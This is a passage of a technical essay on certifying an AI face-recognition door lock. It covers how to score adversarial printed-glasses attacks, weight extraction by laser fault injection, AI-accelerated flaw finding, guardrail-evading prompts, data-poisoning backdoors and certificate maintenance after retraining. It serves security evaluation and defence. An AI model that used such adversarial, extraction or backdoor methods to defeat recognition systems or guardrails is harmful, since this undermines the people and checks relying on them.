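Patterns that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore practise on a public face network, without the weights of the door's own network. This makes the knowledge factor hard to score. If the laboratory believes that the glasses can only be designed with the weights, and the developer guards the weights as critical information, the factor rises from 3 to 11 points and the total from 21 to 29. The unit would then withstand the attack even at EAL7. Evaluators who receive the weights from the developer need a separate experiment to find out whether their attack would also have worked without them.

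Practice attempts also take little time. Blocking a badge after three failures protects the unit at the data centre, but an attacker who buys a unit is its administrator and can unblock badges at will. At one attempt every five seconds, 10,000 attempts take about 14 hours, too little to add any points for time to the rating.

An attack requires expertise only until somebody writes software that carries it out. This happens with conventional products too, but machine-learning researchers commonly publish their code with their papers.

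Adding up the factors may be a mistake. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models in self-driving cars, uses four separate values because no single value could represent the attacker's effort. A scheme still needs a threshold for passing or failing, but a laboratory can publish the scores for the five factors next to the total. The buyer could then see which points would disappear if a tool for the attack became public.

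### Reading and changing the weights on the chip

Keeping the weights secret is difficult when every customer receives a copy. Hettinga's *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* describes how CEA-Leti, a French research institute, examined neural networks on 32-bit microcontrollers, the small processors found in many connected devices. The researchers could learn about the weights of a protected network by disturbing the memory with a laser and comparing the network's decisions with and without the disturbance. They also found that changing a handful of stored bits could significantly degrade a network that processes images.

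The evaluation is useful because it treats the network as a physical part of a device, whereas most work on attacks treats it as a mathematical object. Hettinga gives no success rates or costs, so an evaluator cannot convert the results into points. A laser bench would probably count as specialised or bespoke equipment and would need an expert to operate it. A thief could also hardly set one up beside a guarded door.

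The greater danger for the door is that somebody buys a unit and extracts the model's weights in private. If that person publishes the weights, later attackers won't need to extract them, and the rating loses the 11 points for critical knowledge. The developer can make extraction harder with a tamper-resistant processor, but should not rest the rating on secrecy alone.

### What AI does to time and expertise

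In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, has built its own AI system for penetration testing. Italian certification officials warn in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that attackers use AI to compare a patched program with the old version within minutes to find new flaws.

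This evidence concerns conventional software, but the door unit contains a lot of it. For example, a human expert might need three months to find and exploit a flaw in the publicly available software that processes the camera's pictures. That attack would score 10 points for time, 6 for expertise, 1 for easy access and 4 for specialised equipment, for a total of 21. With a capable AI system, a proficient person might need a week, which would reduce the score for time to 1 and for expertise to 3.

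The outcome then depends on the equipment factor. Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview publicly, and under the standard, equipment with restricted distribution counts as bespoke, which adds 7 points. The total is 12, which fails EAL4. If a comparable system is on general sale, the equipment counts as standard, which adds no points, and the total is 5. Evaluators must use the lowest-scoring combination of factors, so they have to count the AI route wherever it scores lower.

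AI may make less difference to attacks on the network itself, because a program already searches for the harmful pattern. AI would mainly help attackers write that program and make the pattern work when printed. None of this evidence measures how much time that saves.

Schemes have noticed the problem but not resolved it. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic under the time factor, and the 2026 ICCC panel description *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping. Laboratories can use the same systems to find flaws before attackers do. If they don't, they will overestimate how long an attack takes.

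### Why passing one round of attacks proves little

Researchers have proposed many ways to make networks resist altered inputs. Repeatedly, a defence has satisfied the researchers who proposed it, then failed against an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) shows how an evaluation can make a model look harder to attack than it is. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested each defence with attacks built for undefended networks. Some of its attack programs also contained errors that made them much too weak. It reported the average result over many attacks instead of the result of the best one, which can hide the one attack that works.

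The door's developer might add a detector that rejects faces with brightly patterned glasses. If the evaluators try only the glasses that worked before, the detector catches every pair and the unit appears secure. An adaptive evaluator looks for a new pattern that fools both the detector and the face network. Only this second test gives much evidence of how the unit would resist a thief who knows about the detector.

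The Common Criteria allows adaptive testing, because evaluators at EAL5 have the design documents and must act as the attacker. But it does not specify how long they should keep adapting their attacks. The developer and the laboratory should agree on this before testing starts, for example by allowing two months of an expert's time to match the effort stated in the claim. The laboratory should restart testing whenever the developer changes the defence, and should report the most successful attack for each badge holder it tested.

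A large public competition in 2025 found that attacks on language-model agents through their prompts had a nearly perfect success rate. Vassilev (2025) notes this result in a preprint that offers a mathematical reason for such failures.

### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) of NIST argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

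The argument starts from a policy that forbids some prompts and a checker that verifies statements about them by means of proofs. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. The proof then takes a large number *n* and considers the statement

"every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. A program could search through all prompts and all proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. This program can be short, because apart from a fixed part it only has to contain the number *n*, and a million takes just 20 bits to write down. If the search succeeded, a short program would output a prompt that only long programs can output,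 which is impossible. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev's proof does not seem to establish its conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot confirm a statement about the length of programs, but a guardrail does not need to know that length to block a prompt. A guardrail that refuses everything would block every forbidden prompt, though the product would be useless. Vassilev also defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy blocks the prompt in the proof by definition. The competition results are better evidence that guardrails fail in practice.

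A second version of the theorem covers systems that accept prompts only up to a fixed length, but its argument doesn't work for the door's network, which accepts only pictures of a fixed size. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels takes about 300,000 bits, and a program that prints it is hardly longer, so *n* cannot usefully exceed that figure. The searching program has to include the checker. If the checker is as large as a face network with millions of weights, the searching program is longer than *n* and the contradiction no longer arises.

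Vassilev limits the security results to systems that hold undesirable information that someone might extract through prompts. Proving things about the door's network is hard because the proofs take a lot of computing time and because no formula defines who is a stranger. Neither obstacle is related to Gödel's theorems.

### Whether this defeats certification

Based on the paper, NIST advised organisations in June 2026 to give up the "one and done" model of security. It recommends that they keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

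A certificate for an AI product can still have value even though the theorem shows that some successful attack always exists. At EAL5, a certificate means that the evaluators found no successful attack below 20 points, and the method has a category for known attacks above that line. Vassilev's proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works or an estimate of how much effort the search would take. NIST's aim is close to what the attack-potential table is meant to measure.

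A more serious obstacle is how little effort real attacks take. If laymen can get past a chatbot's guardrails in an afternoon with prompts from the internet, the attack scores about 0 and the product fails at every level, with or without a theorem. The door also fails once a tool for the printed-glasses attack is public, provided that the certified claim depends on the network.

In the keypad version, the claim does not depend on the network, so even perfect glasses do not change the verdict. The evaluators can spend their time on the controller and the channel that carries the score. They should also examine the keypad, because a layman standing behind an employee can read a PIN, an attack that rates zero points. The certified claim excludes thieves who know the PIN, but the developer should still fit a hood over the keys.

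## Operating the product and keeping its certificate valid after updates

A laboratory examines the door unit for a few months, but the data centre may run it for ten years. In that time the lamps, the staff, the known attacks and the unit's software will change. To keep relying on the certificate, the data centre needs evidence that its unit still matches the one the laboratory examined. The developer also needs a way to extend the certificate to new versions without repeating the whole evaluation.

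### Reaching the evaluated configuration and staying in it

Administrators rely on the developer's guide to put the device into its evaluated configuration. Evaluators test the guide by following it on a new device, and Patel reports that they sometimes have to restore factory settings because a step is missing or a menu has been renamed. Some devices lose a setting at the next reboot, and nobody notices because the device still works. Developers often put the certified settings in a separate supplement, so an administrator who uses the ordinary manual can run a certified device for years without knowing the supplement exists.

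Patel's main remedy is a status command that shows whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. On the door unit, the command could check the hash of the weights, the threshold, the software versions and the limit of three attempts against the certified values. It would then warn an administrator who had lowered the threshold and forgotten about it.

The command cannot check what the Security Target assumes about the unit's surroundings, so the data centre has to do that itself.

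| Assumption | How it could fail | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The lighting stays within the permitted range | An electrician fits brighter lamps | The unit measures the brightness of every picture and raises an alarm |
| A guard watches the entrance | The site drops the night shift | A colleague in patterned glasses tries to get in once a month |
| Former employees hand in their badges | The badge office falls behind | Monthly comparison of valid badges with the payroll |
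| No close relative of a badge holder tries to get in | An employee's sister joins the cleaning firm | A question about relatives when the office issues a badge |

### Detecting shifted input data

Dust on the lens, a new lamp or winter hats can make the camera's pictures differ from those in the laboratory's trials, and employees' faces slowly change after they enrol. Engineers call these changes data drift.

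Drift that causes false rejections is easy to notice. Suppose the unit handles 500 attempts a day, nearly all by genuine badge holders, and normally refuses 2 per cent, or 10 a day. An alarm set at 20 refusals a day would go off by chance about once in 300 working days. If a new lamp doubled the refusal rate to 4 per cent, the alarm would go off on just over half of days, while the rate was still within the limit of 5 per cent.

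Wrong acceptances leave no such trace, because the log shows a valid badge and a passing score. Few strangers try the door, so a unit that accepted one in ten of them might run for years before anybody noticed. The data centre could use its own staff as stand-ins for strangers. Each night, a program could compare that day's picture of each of 400 employees with the stored data of the other 399, making 159,600 comparisons. If the network normally confuses 1 pair in 2,000, about 80 will match. A jump to 160 would show that something had changed, but it would not give the error rate for strangers, because the same 400 people appear every night. The data centre would also have to protect the scores, because an attacker could use them to adjust a disguise.

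These checks rely on averages over many pictures, so they will not reveal a thief who fools the system with printed glasses and adds only one picture to the daily count.

### What counts as a flaw report

Under EUCC, the European scheme, the certificate holder must publish a way for users and researchers to report vulnerabilities. The holder must also record each potential vulnerability and analyse its impact on the certified product (consolidated regulation, EUR-Lex, 2025).

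The developer of the door's network first has to decide what counts as a vulnerability. If an employee reports that a colleague got in with the wrong badge, the network may still be within its limit of 1 in 1,000. The data centre can give that employee a different kind of check and leave the network unchanged. A report that a certain hat opens the door for many people is more serious, because anyone can buy the hat. The developer should therefore ask everyone who reports a problem whether the attempt works again, and whether it works with other people and other badges. It should also keep reports that look harmless, since a cluster of them from one site may be the first sign of drift.

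### How many vulnerabilities come to light after certification

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched certified products with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the maker, name and version of the products that each vulnerability affects. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria portal. Their program matched a certified product to a database entry if the makers were identical, the versions agreed and the product names were similar enough.

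The program found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates. About 59 per cent of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, and the rest were public before it. Mariia Bakhtina, a member of the team, gives this share as roughly 6 in 10 in a Help Net Security interview, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*.

The program found vulnerabilities for about 7 per cent of the certificates, so the figure does not mean that 6 in 10 certified products were vulnerable. Even the 7 per cent is hard to interpret, because the program could link only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 per cent of the matches correct. The program also ignored evaluation boundaries, so some of the vulnerabilities may lie in parts that no laboratory examined.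 But the database does not list every vulnerability, so the true number is probably higher.

The researchers left out smartcards because that industry rarely reports its flaws to the database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, including ROCA. The omission matters for high assurance because smartcards hold 72 per cent of the active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). The finding therefore applies much better to firewalls, operating systems and similar products than to the products with the deepest evaluations.

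Among the remaining products, those at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (rank correlation −0.28), but not noticeably fewer. A deeper evaluation may prevent some of the worst flaws, but operators still need to install patches.

### Install the fix or keep the certificate

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed picture lets an attacker take over the software that processes the camera images. The developer releases a fix within a week. If the data centre installs it, the door no longer runs the certified version, but waiting for a new certificate leaves the door with a flaw that attackers know about. Patel calls this a choice between two goods and notes that certification schemes work far more slowly than attackers.

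Installing the fix is usually the better choice, because a certificate is only evidence of security, and a known flaw contradicts that evidence. But procurement rules may require a certified version, and the administrator may have no power to make an exception. The developer can help by making sure the evaluated configuration includes a fallback mode in which the camera is off and a guard admits people. The data centre could then use that mode until the fix is certified. This would avoid the flawed software and stay within the certificate's terms, but give the guard more work.

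For models the dilemma may become permanent, since Vassilev's argument implies that developers must keep updating their defences against new attacks.

### Assurance continuity, step by step

The official procedure for extending a certificate to a changed product is called assurance continuity. Under EUCC it has four steps.

1. The developer writes an impact analysis report. It describes each change, lists the evidence that the change affects, explains how the developer updated that evidence, and concludes what the change does to the product's assurance.
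2. The certification body checks these conclusions and decides whether the change is minor or major.
3. If the change is minor, the existing certificate stays in force and the certification body adds a maintenance report to it.
4. If the change is major, the laboratory re-evaluates the product and reuses every earlier result that still applies. The certification body can then issue a new certificate.

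The original regulation did not define minor and major changes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* added definitions in December 2025. A change is minor if it does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and major if it *may* do so. A change is therefore major if the developer cannot rule out an adverse effect.

| Usually minor | Usually major |
|---|---|
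| Editorial corrections | A fix for an exploitable vulnerability |
| Changes to the surroundings that leave the evaluation target as it was | Changes to the claimed assurance requirements, other than flaw remediation |
| Changes to the evaluation target that do not affect the evidence | Changes to the protection of the development environment that could affect secure development |
| | Several minor changes with a significant combined effect |

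The Commission adds that even a bug fix in one small part of a product can be a major change, because its effects are hard to predict.

The Orange Book, which predates the Common Criteria, had a ratings maintenance programme, which Matt Bishop's textbook describes. The developer updated the evidence for each new version and wrote a report, and a technical review board decided whether the old rating still applied. Structural changes and some new functions could require a new evaluation. EUCC divides the work in much the same way, with the developer analysing the change and an outside body judging the analysis.

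Buyers cannot read the impact analysis, which is the weak point of certificate maintenance. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates for products with vulnerabilities that had become public after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the guidance to have administrators keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued. In several, the vulnerabilities were declared outside the evaluation target, but the reasons were given only in the confidential impact analysis, so buyers could not check whether they were sound.

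### Faster routes for patches, and new attacks on an unchanged product

EUCC makes it easier to patch a certified product if the developer prepares for it. During the first certification, the developer can submit its procedure for producing and installing patches, and the laboratory checks that the procedure and the update mechanism work as described. Afterwards, the developer can apply a patch first and then has five working days to notify the right party.

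| What the patch changes | What the developer does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Only functions outside the evaluation target | Reports it to the certification body | Nothing |
| A minor change that the developer specified in advance | Sends it to the laboratory for review | The certification body updates it |
| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may install it in the meantime | The certification body starts work on certifying the patched version |

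The data centre therefore no longer has to wait for the re-evaluation to end before a critical flaw is patched. It should still ask the certification body how it treats patched units in the meantime, because products sold under the certificate must be "strictly identical" to the certified one. If fixing a less serious flaw requires a major change, that change goes through an ordinary review.

A product that hasn't changed can also lose its certificate because attackers have improved. EUCC certificates normally last at most five years, and the holder can ask for a re-assessment at any time. The laboratory then mainly repeats the vulnerability analysis. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

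This could happen to the door if somebody published a tool for designing printed glasses, which would lower the score of an attack using such glasses from 21 points to 2. The developer would have to calculate the new score and report the problem. If it could not repair the network, the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate. If a repair looked possible, the body could suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority could extend the suspension to at most a year. Retraining a network may take days, but recruiting 3,000 new strangers to test it could easily take longer than 42 days. The developer may prefer a certificate with a different scope, in which the unit includes a keypad and no claim relies on the face check.

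Certified components add their own deadlines. If the door unit stores its keys on a certified chip, the developer may have had the two certified together as a composite product. Janovsky and colleagues write that the German and Dutch schemes require the oldest certificate in a composite product's chain of certificates to be re-evaluated every 18 months.

### Retraining the door's network for a new camera

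The maker of the door's camera stops producing it, and the replacement has a different lens and sensor. The requirements stay the same, but the old network performs poorly on the new camera's pictures. The developer adds 20,000 of them to its million training pictures and retrains the network from the start.

With the whole unit inside the boundary, the impact analysis has to go through the evidence item by item.

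| Evidence | Does it survive? | What the developer or laboratory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and claims in the Security Target | Yes | Update the version numbers and the camera model |
| Proof of the lock rules | Yes | Nothing, because the proof holds for every possible score |
| Review of the controller's code | Yes, if the hashes match | Nothing |
| Review of the image preparation code | In part | Review what changed for the new camera |
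| Records of the old training pictures | Yes | Document the 20,000 new ones in the same way |
| Review of the training program | Yes, if the hashes match | Nothing |
| Repetition of the training run | No | The laboratory chooses a new seed and repeats the run |
| Trials with strangers and badge holders | No | Repeat them with the new camera |
| Trials with fakes | No | Repeat them, since the new sensor may see a printed photograph differently |
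| Proofs about the old weights | No | Run the verifier again |
| Vulnerability analysis | Only the method and the list of attacks | Try the attacks again and look for new ones |
| Threshold | No | Choose it again before the trials |
| Installation guide | In part | State the new lighting limits and explain how staff enrol again |

The last row is easy to overlook. The new network produces different numbers for the same face, so the stored lists are useless and all 400 employees have to enrol again. If enrolment is rushed, a thief with a stolen badge could register their own face under the badge holder's name. The guide should require a guard to check an identity card at every enrolment.

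Most of the evidence that remains valid concerns the controller. Nearly all the evidence for the limit of 1 in 1,000 has to be produced again, including the trials with people, which are among the most expensive parts of the evaluation.

The version with the keypad is much easier to keep certified. If the camera and the network are outside the evaluation target, and the developer included its patch procedure in the certification, the developer only has to report the new network within five working days, and the certificate does not change. The developer can then retrain as often as it likes, which is a strong practical reason to treat the score as an untrusted input.

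### Why a small change to the data can be a major change

None of the Commission's examples concerns a trained model, so the certification body would have to apply the general definition. Under that definition, the developer would have a weak argument if it claimed that the change is minor because 20,000 pictures are only 2 per cent of the training data.

The share of training data changed in an update is a poor measure of the update's effect on the network. Even a new random seed can lead to very different weights, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images among the new ones might be enough to plant a backdoor. In conventional software, a reviewer can often show that a changed function does not affect the rest of the program, but nobody can show this for a retrained network, because training may change every weight.

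Equal error rates do not show that an updated face-recognition network is as secure as the old one. Both may accept 1 stranger in 1,000 but not the same strangers, and a mask that the old network rejected might now open the door.

Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose the original network wrongly accepts 0.6 strangers in 1,000, and each of five updates raises the rate by 0.1. After the fifth update the rate is 1.1, which is over the limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.6 to 0.7, the laboratory would need about 800,000 attempts with each version. It should therefore test every version against the original limit rather than against the previous version.

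A change to the network may harm assurance even if the developer's trials show that the new network makes fewer mistakes than the old one, because the laboratory has not checked those trials and they do not cover attackers. Once the laboratory has repeated the trials and the attacks, it has done most of a re-evaluation. A change to the data is clearly minor only if it leaves the weights unchanged, for example when the developer corrects a misspelt name in the list of sources.

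### Proposals for approving changes faster

Regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to avoid re-evaluating a product after every update. Each saves time by dropping something that a certificate currently provides.

| Approach | What becomes quicker | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve planned changes in advance | Any update within the plan | An independent check of each new version |
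| Certify the development process | Any update that follows the process | A statement about the version in use |
| Certify a small, stable core | Any update outside the core | Claims about everything outside it |
| Certify continuously | Routine checks after each update | Whatever the automatic measurements miss |
| Run old and new versions side by side | Evidence from real use | Prompt repairs, while the old version stays in charge |

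Some laws already allow changes to be approved in advance. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly accepts plans for future changes to medical devices, called predetermined change control plans. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks makers to describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks.

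A plan for the door might allow retraining on new pictures from three named cameras, with the same network structure and training program, provided the new network wrongly accepts none of 2,995 new strangers in a test. If the laboratory runs the test, the plan saves little time, but a developer who runs it can train several networks and release whichever one passes. A network exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five such networks passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A fixed test also works well for the accidental errors that mostly worry medical regulators, but a fixed test for a door lock would not include next year's attacks. EUCC's own form of advance approval covers only minor changes, so a retrained network inside the boundary would probably not qualify.

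Patel raises two options for software that changes every week. The first is to certify the process. The laboratory would examine how the developer collects data, trains and tests, and would then spot-check some of the resulting versions. If it examined one release in five at random, a bad release would have an 80 per cent chance of going unexamined. A sound process makes a bad release less likely, but the data centre would no longer have independent evidence about the network in its own door. The second option is to certify a small core and let the periphery change, which is the principle behind the version with the keypad. Patel considers neither option ready for a scheme to use.

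**Continuous certification** replaces occasional evaluations with repeated automatic checks. In *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena criticised existing schemes for planning re-certification from a fixed model of the system, which becomes inaccurate as the system evolves. They propose modelling the system's behaviour and using that model to avoid unnecessary re-certification. They designed the scheme for distributed services and tested it on a data set they built from public data sets. Relying on it for a neural network would be risky, because a model of the network's ordinary behaviour would not reveal a backdoor.

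ETSI's method is continuous auditing based conformity assessment, or CABCA. ETSI (2026) announced the specification in January and says it supports the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after sale. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works. The provider translates the rules that apply to its system into metrics with thresholds. A scheduled date, a model update or a sign of data drift then starts an assessment cycle, in which software collects logs, test results and data samples and compares them with the thresholds. The provider can judge the results itself or share them with outside auditors, and a certification body can use the same evidence.

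CABCA would suit monitoring of the door's false rejections and lighting, which the unit can measure daily. It could also start a test on stored photographs as soon as the developer produces new weights. But the data centre's main claim concerns wrong acceptances, which the unit cannot detect. A threshold also cannot replace an evaluator who invents a new mask. The method is therefore a good way to organise operational evidence, but it does not supply the vulnerability analysis that EAL5 requires.

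*Evidence-centric certification maintenance*, a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz, directly addresses learned components. Patel describes it as a set of mechanisms for keeping certification evidence current as such systems change.

*Towards Dynamic Dependable Systems Through Evidence-Based Continuous Certification* (2020) proposes running the old and new versions side by side in the same system. A supervisor monitors both, and the new version takes over once it has behaved correctly for long enough. The full proposal requires both versions to explain their decisions in a logical language, which a face-recognition network cannot do. The data centre could still use a simpler form, mounting the new camera beside the old one for a month and letting the new network score every visitor without controlling the lock. At 500 attempts a day, 22 working days would yield 11,000 attempts, nearly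 all by genuine badge holders. This would provide excellent evidence about false rejections under real lighting, but almost no evidence about whether the network would wrongly accept strangers.

A developer who keeps the network inside the boundary at EAL5 should therefore budget for a re-evaluation after every retraining. The developer can reduce the cost by combining improvements into one retraining a year, leaving the controller's code unchanged, and asking the laboratory to recruit the next group of strangers before the new network is ready.

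## Whether changing requirements undermine the evidence

A new camera in the door unit changes the product but not the requirements. In iterative development, usually called agile development, the requirements change too. Teams build the product in short rounds called sprints, and after each one they show the customer the result and revise the requirements. The data centre might ask for a stricter limit on wrong acceptances after one sprint, and for protection against a new kind of thief after another. By then, the laboratory may already have collected evidence for the old requirements.

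### The argument, premise by premise

1. Evidence supports a particular claim about a particular artefact. The 3,000 attempts without a wrong acceptance support the claim that one version of the unit accepts at most 1 stranger in 1,000.
2. Iterative development changes claims after the evidence for them exists.
3. The security case therefore ends up citing evidence for claims that the developer no longer makes.

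A critic can go further and conclude that a high-assurance product needs requirements that the developer fixes at the start and never touches again.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes the same problem for safety cases. After a change, old evidence may reflect earlier versions of the design or earlier assumptions about the system's environment. The claims may also no longer make sense or match the system's intended use.

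Claims also change during conventional evaluations. Patel found signs of this in published Security Targets. One Security Target's revision history shows that its developer expanded the evaluation boundary in response to the certifier's comments. Another developer removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one. Each amendment reopens the scheme's review.

The third step follows only if nobody revises the security case when the claims change. Otherwise, the argument shows only that a security case needs maintenance. It remains true that 3,000 strangers tried to get into this version of the unit and none succeeded, but a new requirement from the data centre affects which claims that fact supports, and how strongly.

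Fixing the requirements at the start does not prevent the mismatch either. Patel reports that developers often copy a Security Target from an earlier product, including claims the new product does not meet. The evaluator then finds the false claims midway through testing, when they are most expensive to correct.

### What researchers say about agile development

Research on security cases mostly treats agile development as a practical difficulty that teams can manage. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) examined how a method for building security cases for vehicles would work at a large medical device maker with an established agile workflow. The study recommended a new role in the development process, guidelines for design reviews and production releases, and extra criteria for the "definition of done", the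 checklist a piece of work must satisfy before the team counts it as finished. For the door, one criterion could be that nobody closes a task until the security case cites current evidence for every claim the task affected. The recommendations show how security cases and agile development could fit together, but they are not evidence that the resulting products are more secure.

Security evidence would keep changing even if the requirements did not. Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, point out that security has to deal with malicious opponents whose behaviour is uncertain. Recent security standards therefore require developers to reassess risks continuously, which can produce new evidence throughout a product's life. A developer who froze the requirements after the first sprint would still need to update the evidence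 to account for new attacks.

De la Vara, Nair and colleagues observe in *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards* that companies usually avoid modifying a system once it has a safety certificate, because a modification can require them to produce the whole body of evidence again. De la Vara and colleagues consider this a barrier to innovation. In a security product, avoiding modifications also leaves known weaknesses in place longer.

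*Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification* (Castillo-Effen, 2022), a set of slides from the defence company Lockheed Martin, proposes a way to make evidence easier to renew. Castillo-Effen writes that evidence today comes mostly from manual, inconsistent and poorly documented work, and that assessors examine it at rare and arduous events. In the proposed process, updated requirements enter a continuous loop of development and use, and software generates much of the evidence. Each piece is packaged with its context, its assumptions and the justification for using it, so that another team can tell whether it may reuse the piece. In the slides' example, a drone must stay inside a virtual fence, and a program can run new simulated flights whenever the fence changes. The door's developer could rerun its software tests in the same way, but would still have to recruit strangers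 itself.

### The reply: record what each piece of evidence depends on

If a requirement changes, only the evidence that depends on it needs attention. This answers the argument only if someone has recorded which evidence depends on which requirement.

Jaradat and Graydon propose a simple way to record them. Every item in the project has a version number, and every piece of evidence carries a list of the items from which the developer produced it:

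*m* = {(*a*₁, *v*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *v*ₙ)},

where each *a* is an item and each *v* is the version in use at the time. The evidence is out of date if the current version of any item on its list is higher than the version on the list. Programmers have long used the same idea to decide which parts of a program to compile again.

For the trials with strangers, the list would contain the weights, the threshold, the image preparation code, the camera model, the definition of the test population and the claim itself. If the developer rewrites the controller's log, nothing on the list changes and the trials remain valid. If the developer changes how the unit crops faces, a program can flag the trials for review at once. It can also follow indirect dependencies. For example, the figure for a thief who guesses a PIN and gets past the face check relies on the trials, so it needs review whenever they do.

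Jaradat and Graydon illustrate the method with a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles. An engineer simplifies the software design by moving the tasks of one process into another. The engineer updates the part of the safety argument about those tasks but overlooks a separate analysis, which had shown that the processes never block one another. The list for that analysis includes version 1.0 of the design, so the check would flag the analysis when version 1.1 appears. The paper does not report an implementation, so the example does not test the method.

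The lists flag evidence even after harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake in the design document. They also miss anything nobody thought to write down, such as the brand of lamp in the laboratory.

### How the seL4 kernel's proofs survive change

The seL4 operating-system kernel is a good test of the reply because it has very deep evidence and has kept changing. A kernel is the core program that keeps all other programs apart. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification says. They still change the kernel and repair the proofs along with the code.

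Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, reported the effort that some early changes required. A new function that carried out a short series of existing operations in a single step took a day to design and build, and repairing the proof took less than a week. Adding single-use permissions for answering a message affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but verifying it again took about one person-year. The kernel now created and deleted permissions in new places, which broke rules that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

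The effort required therefore depended on how many other facts relied on the changed part, and the number of changed lines was a poor guide to it. This is what we would expect if the reply is correct. In the first case, almost all of the evidence remained valid. In the second, the developers knew exactly which proofs had failed, because the proof checker runs through every step and stops at any that no longer holds, so stale evidence cannot stay in the collection unnoticed.

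The door's developer can expect the same for the proof of the lock rules. If the data centre wants the controller to block a badge after two failures instead of three, the developer changes one number in the model and runs the checker to see whether the proof still holds. But seL4 is close to the best case for the reply. A machine-checked proof includes the facts used in every step, so the record of dependencies is complete. For a trial with strangers, people have to write that record, and it will omit any dependency they don't foresee. A proof checker also takes any specification as given, so it cannot detect that a revised requirement no longer describes what the customer wants.

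### Three changes to the door's requirements

Suppose the laboratory has finished 3,000 independent trials with strangers and the unit let none of them in. The data centre's operator then changes the requirements, but the network, threshold and camera stay the same.

| New requirement | Value of the 3,000 trials | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 stranger in 500 | More than enough | No further trials |
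| At most 1 stranger in 10,000 | Valid, but too few | About 27,000 further trials |
| The unit must also keep out close relatives of the badge holder | None for the new claim | Trials with relatives |

Loosening the limit from 1 stranger accepted in 1,000 to 1 in 500 leaves the evidence sufficient, because any unit that meets the old limit also meets the new one. The trials are now stronger than they need to be, since a unit exactly at the new limit would have had only a 0.25 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without an error.

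With three attempts per badge, the permitted chance of a break-in rises from about 3 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. The developer has to argue in the Security Target that this higher limit still counters the threat. The trials cannot show this, because they are evidence only that the unit meets the limit.

Customers usually loosen a limit for a reason, though. The data centre probably wants shorter queues, so it will next ask for a lower threshold, which changes the product. A lower threshold can only turn refusals into acceptances, so the trials with badge holders remain valid, but the trials with strangers and fakes no longer support the claim. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. If the laboratory kept the score from every attempt, it can calculate the results for any other threshold without repeating the trials. However, a developer who uses those scores to pick the threshold has tuned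 the product to the test and needs to confirm the result with new strangers.

Tightening the limit to 1 in 10,000 leaves every trial valid, but 3,000 error-free attempts are weak evidence that a unit meets the new limit, because a unit exactly at that limit would produce this result about 74 per cent of the time. The laboratory needs 29,956 error-free attempts for the usual 95 per cent confidence. It can count the first 3,000 towards that total if the version and the test population are the same and the developer did not use those attempts to choose between several networks. A wrong acceptance in any of the remaining 26,956 attempts fails the whole test.

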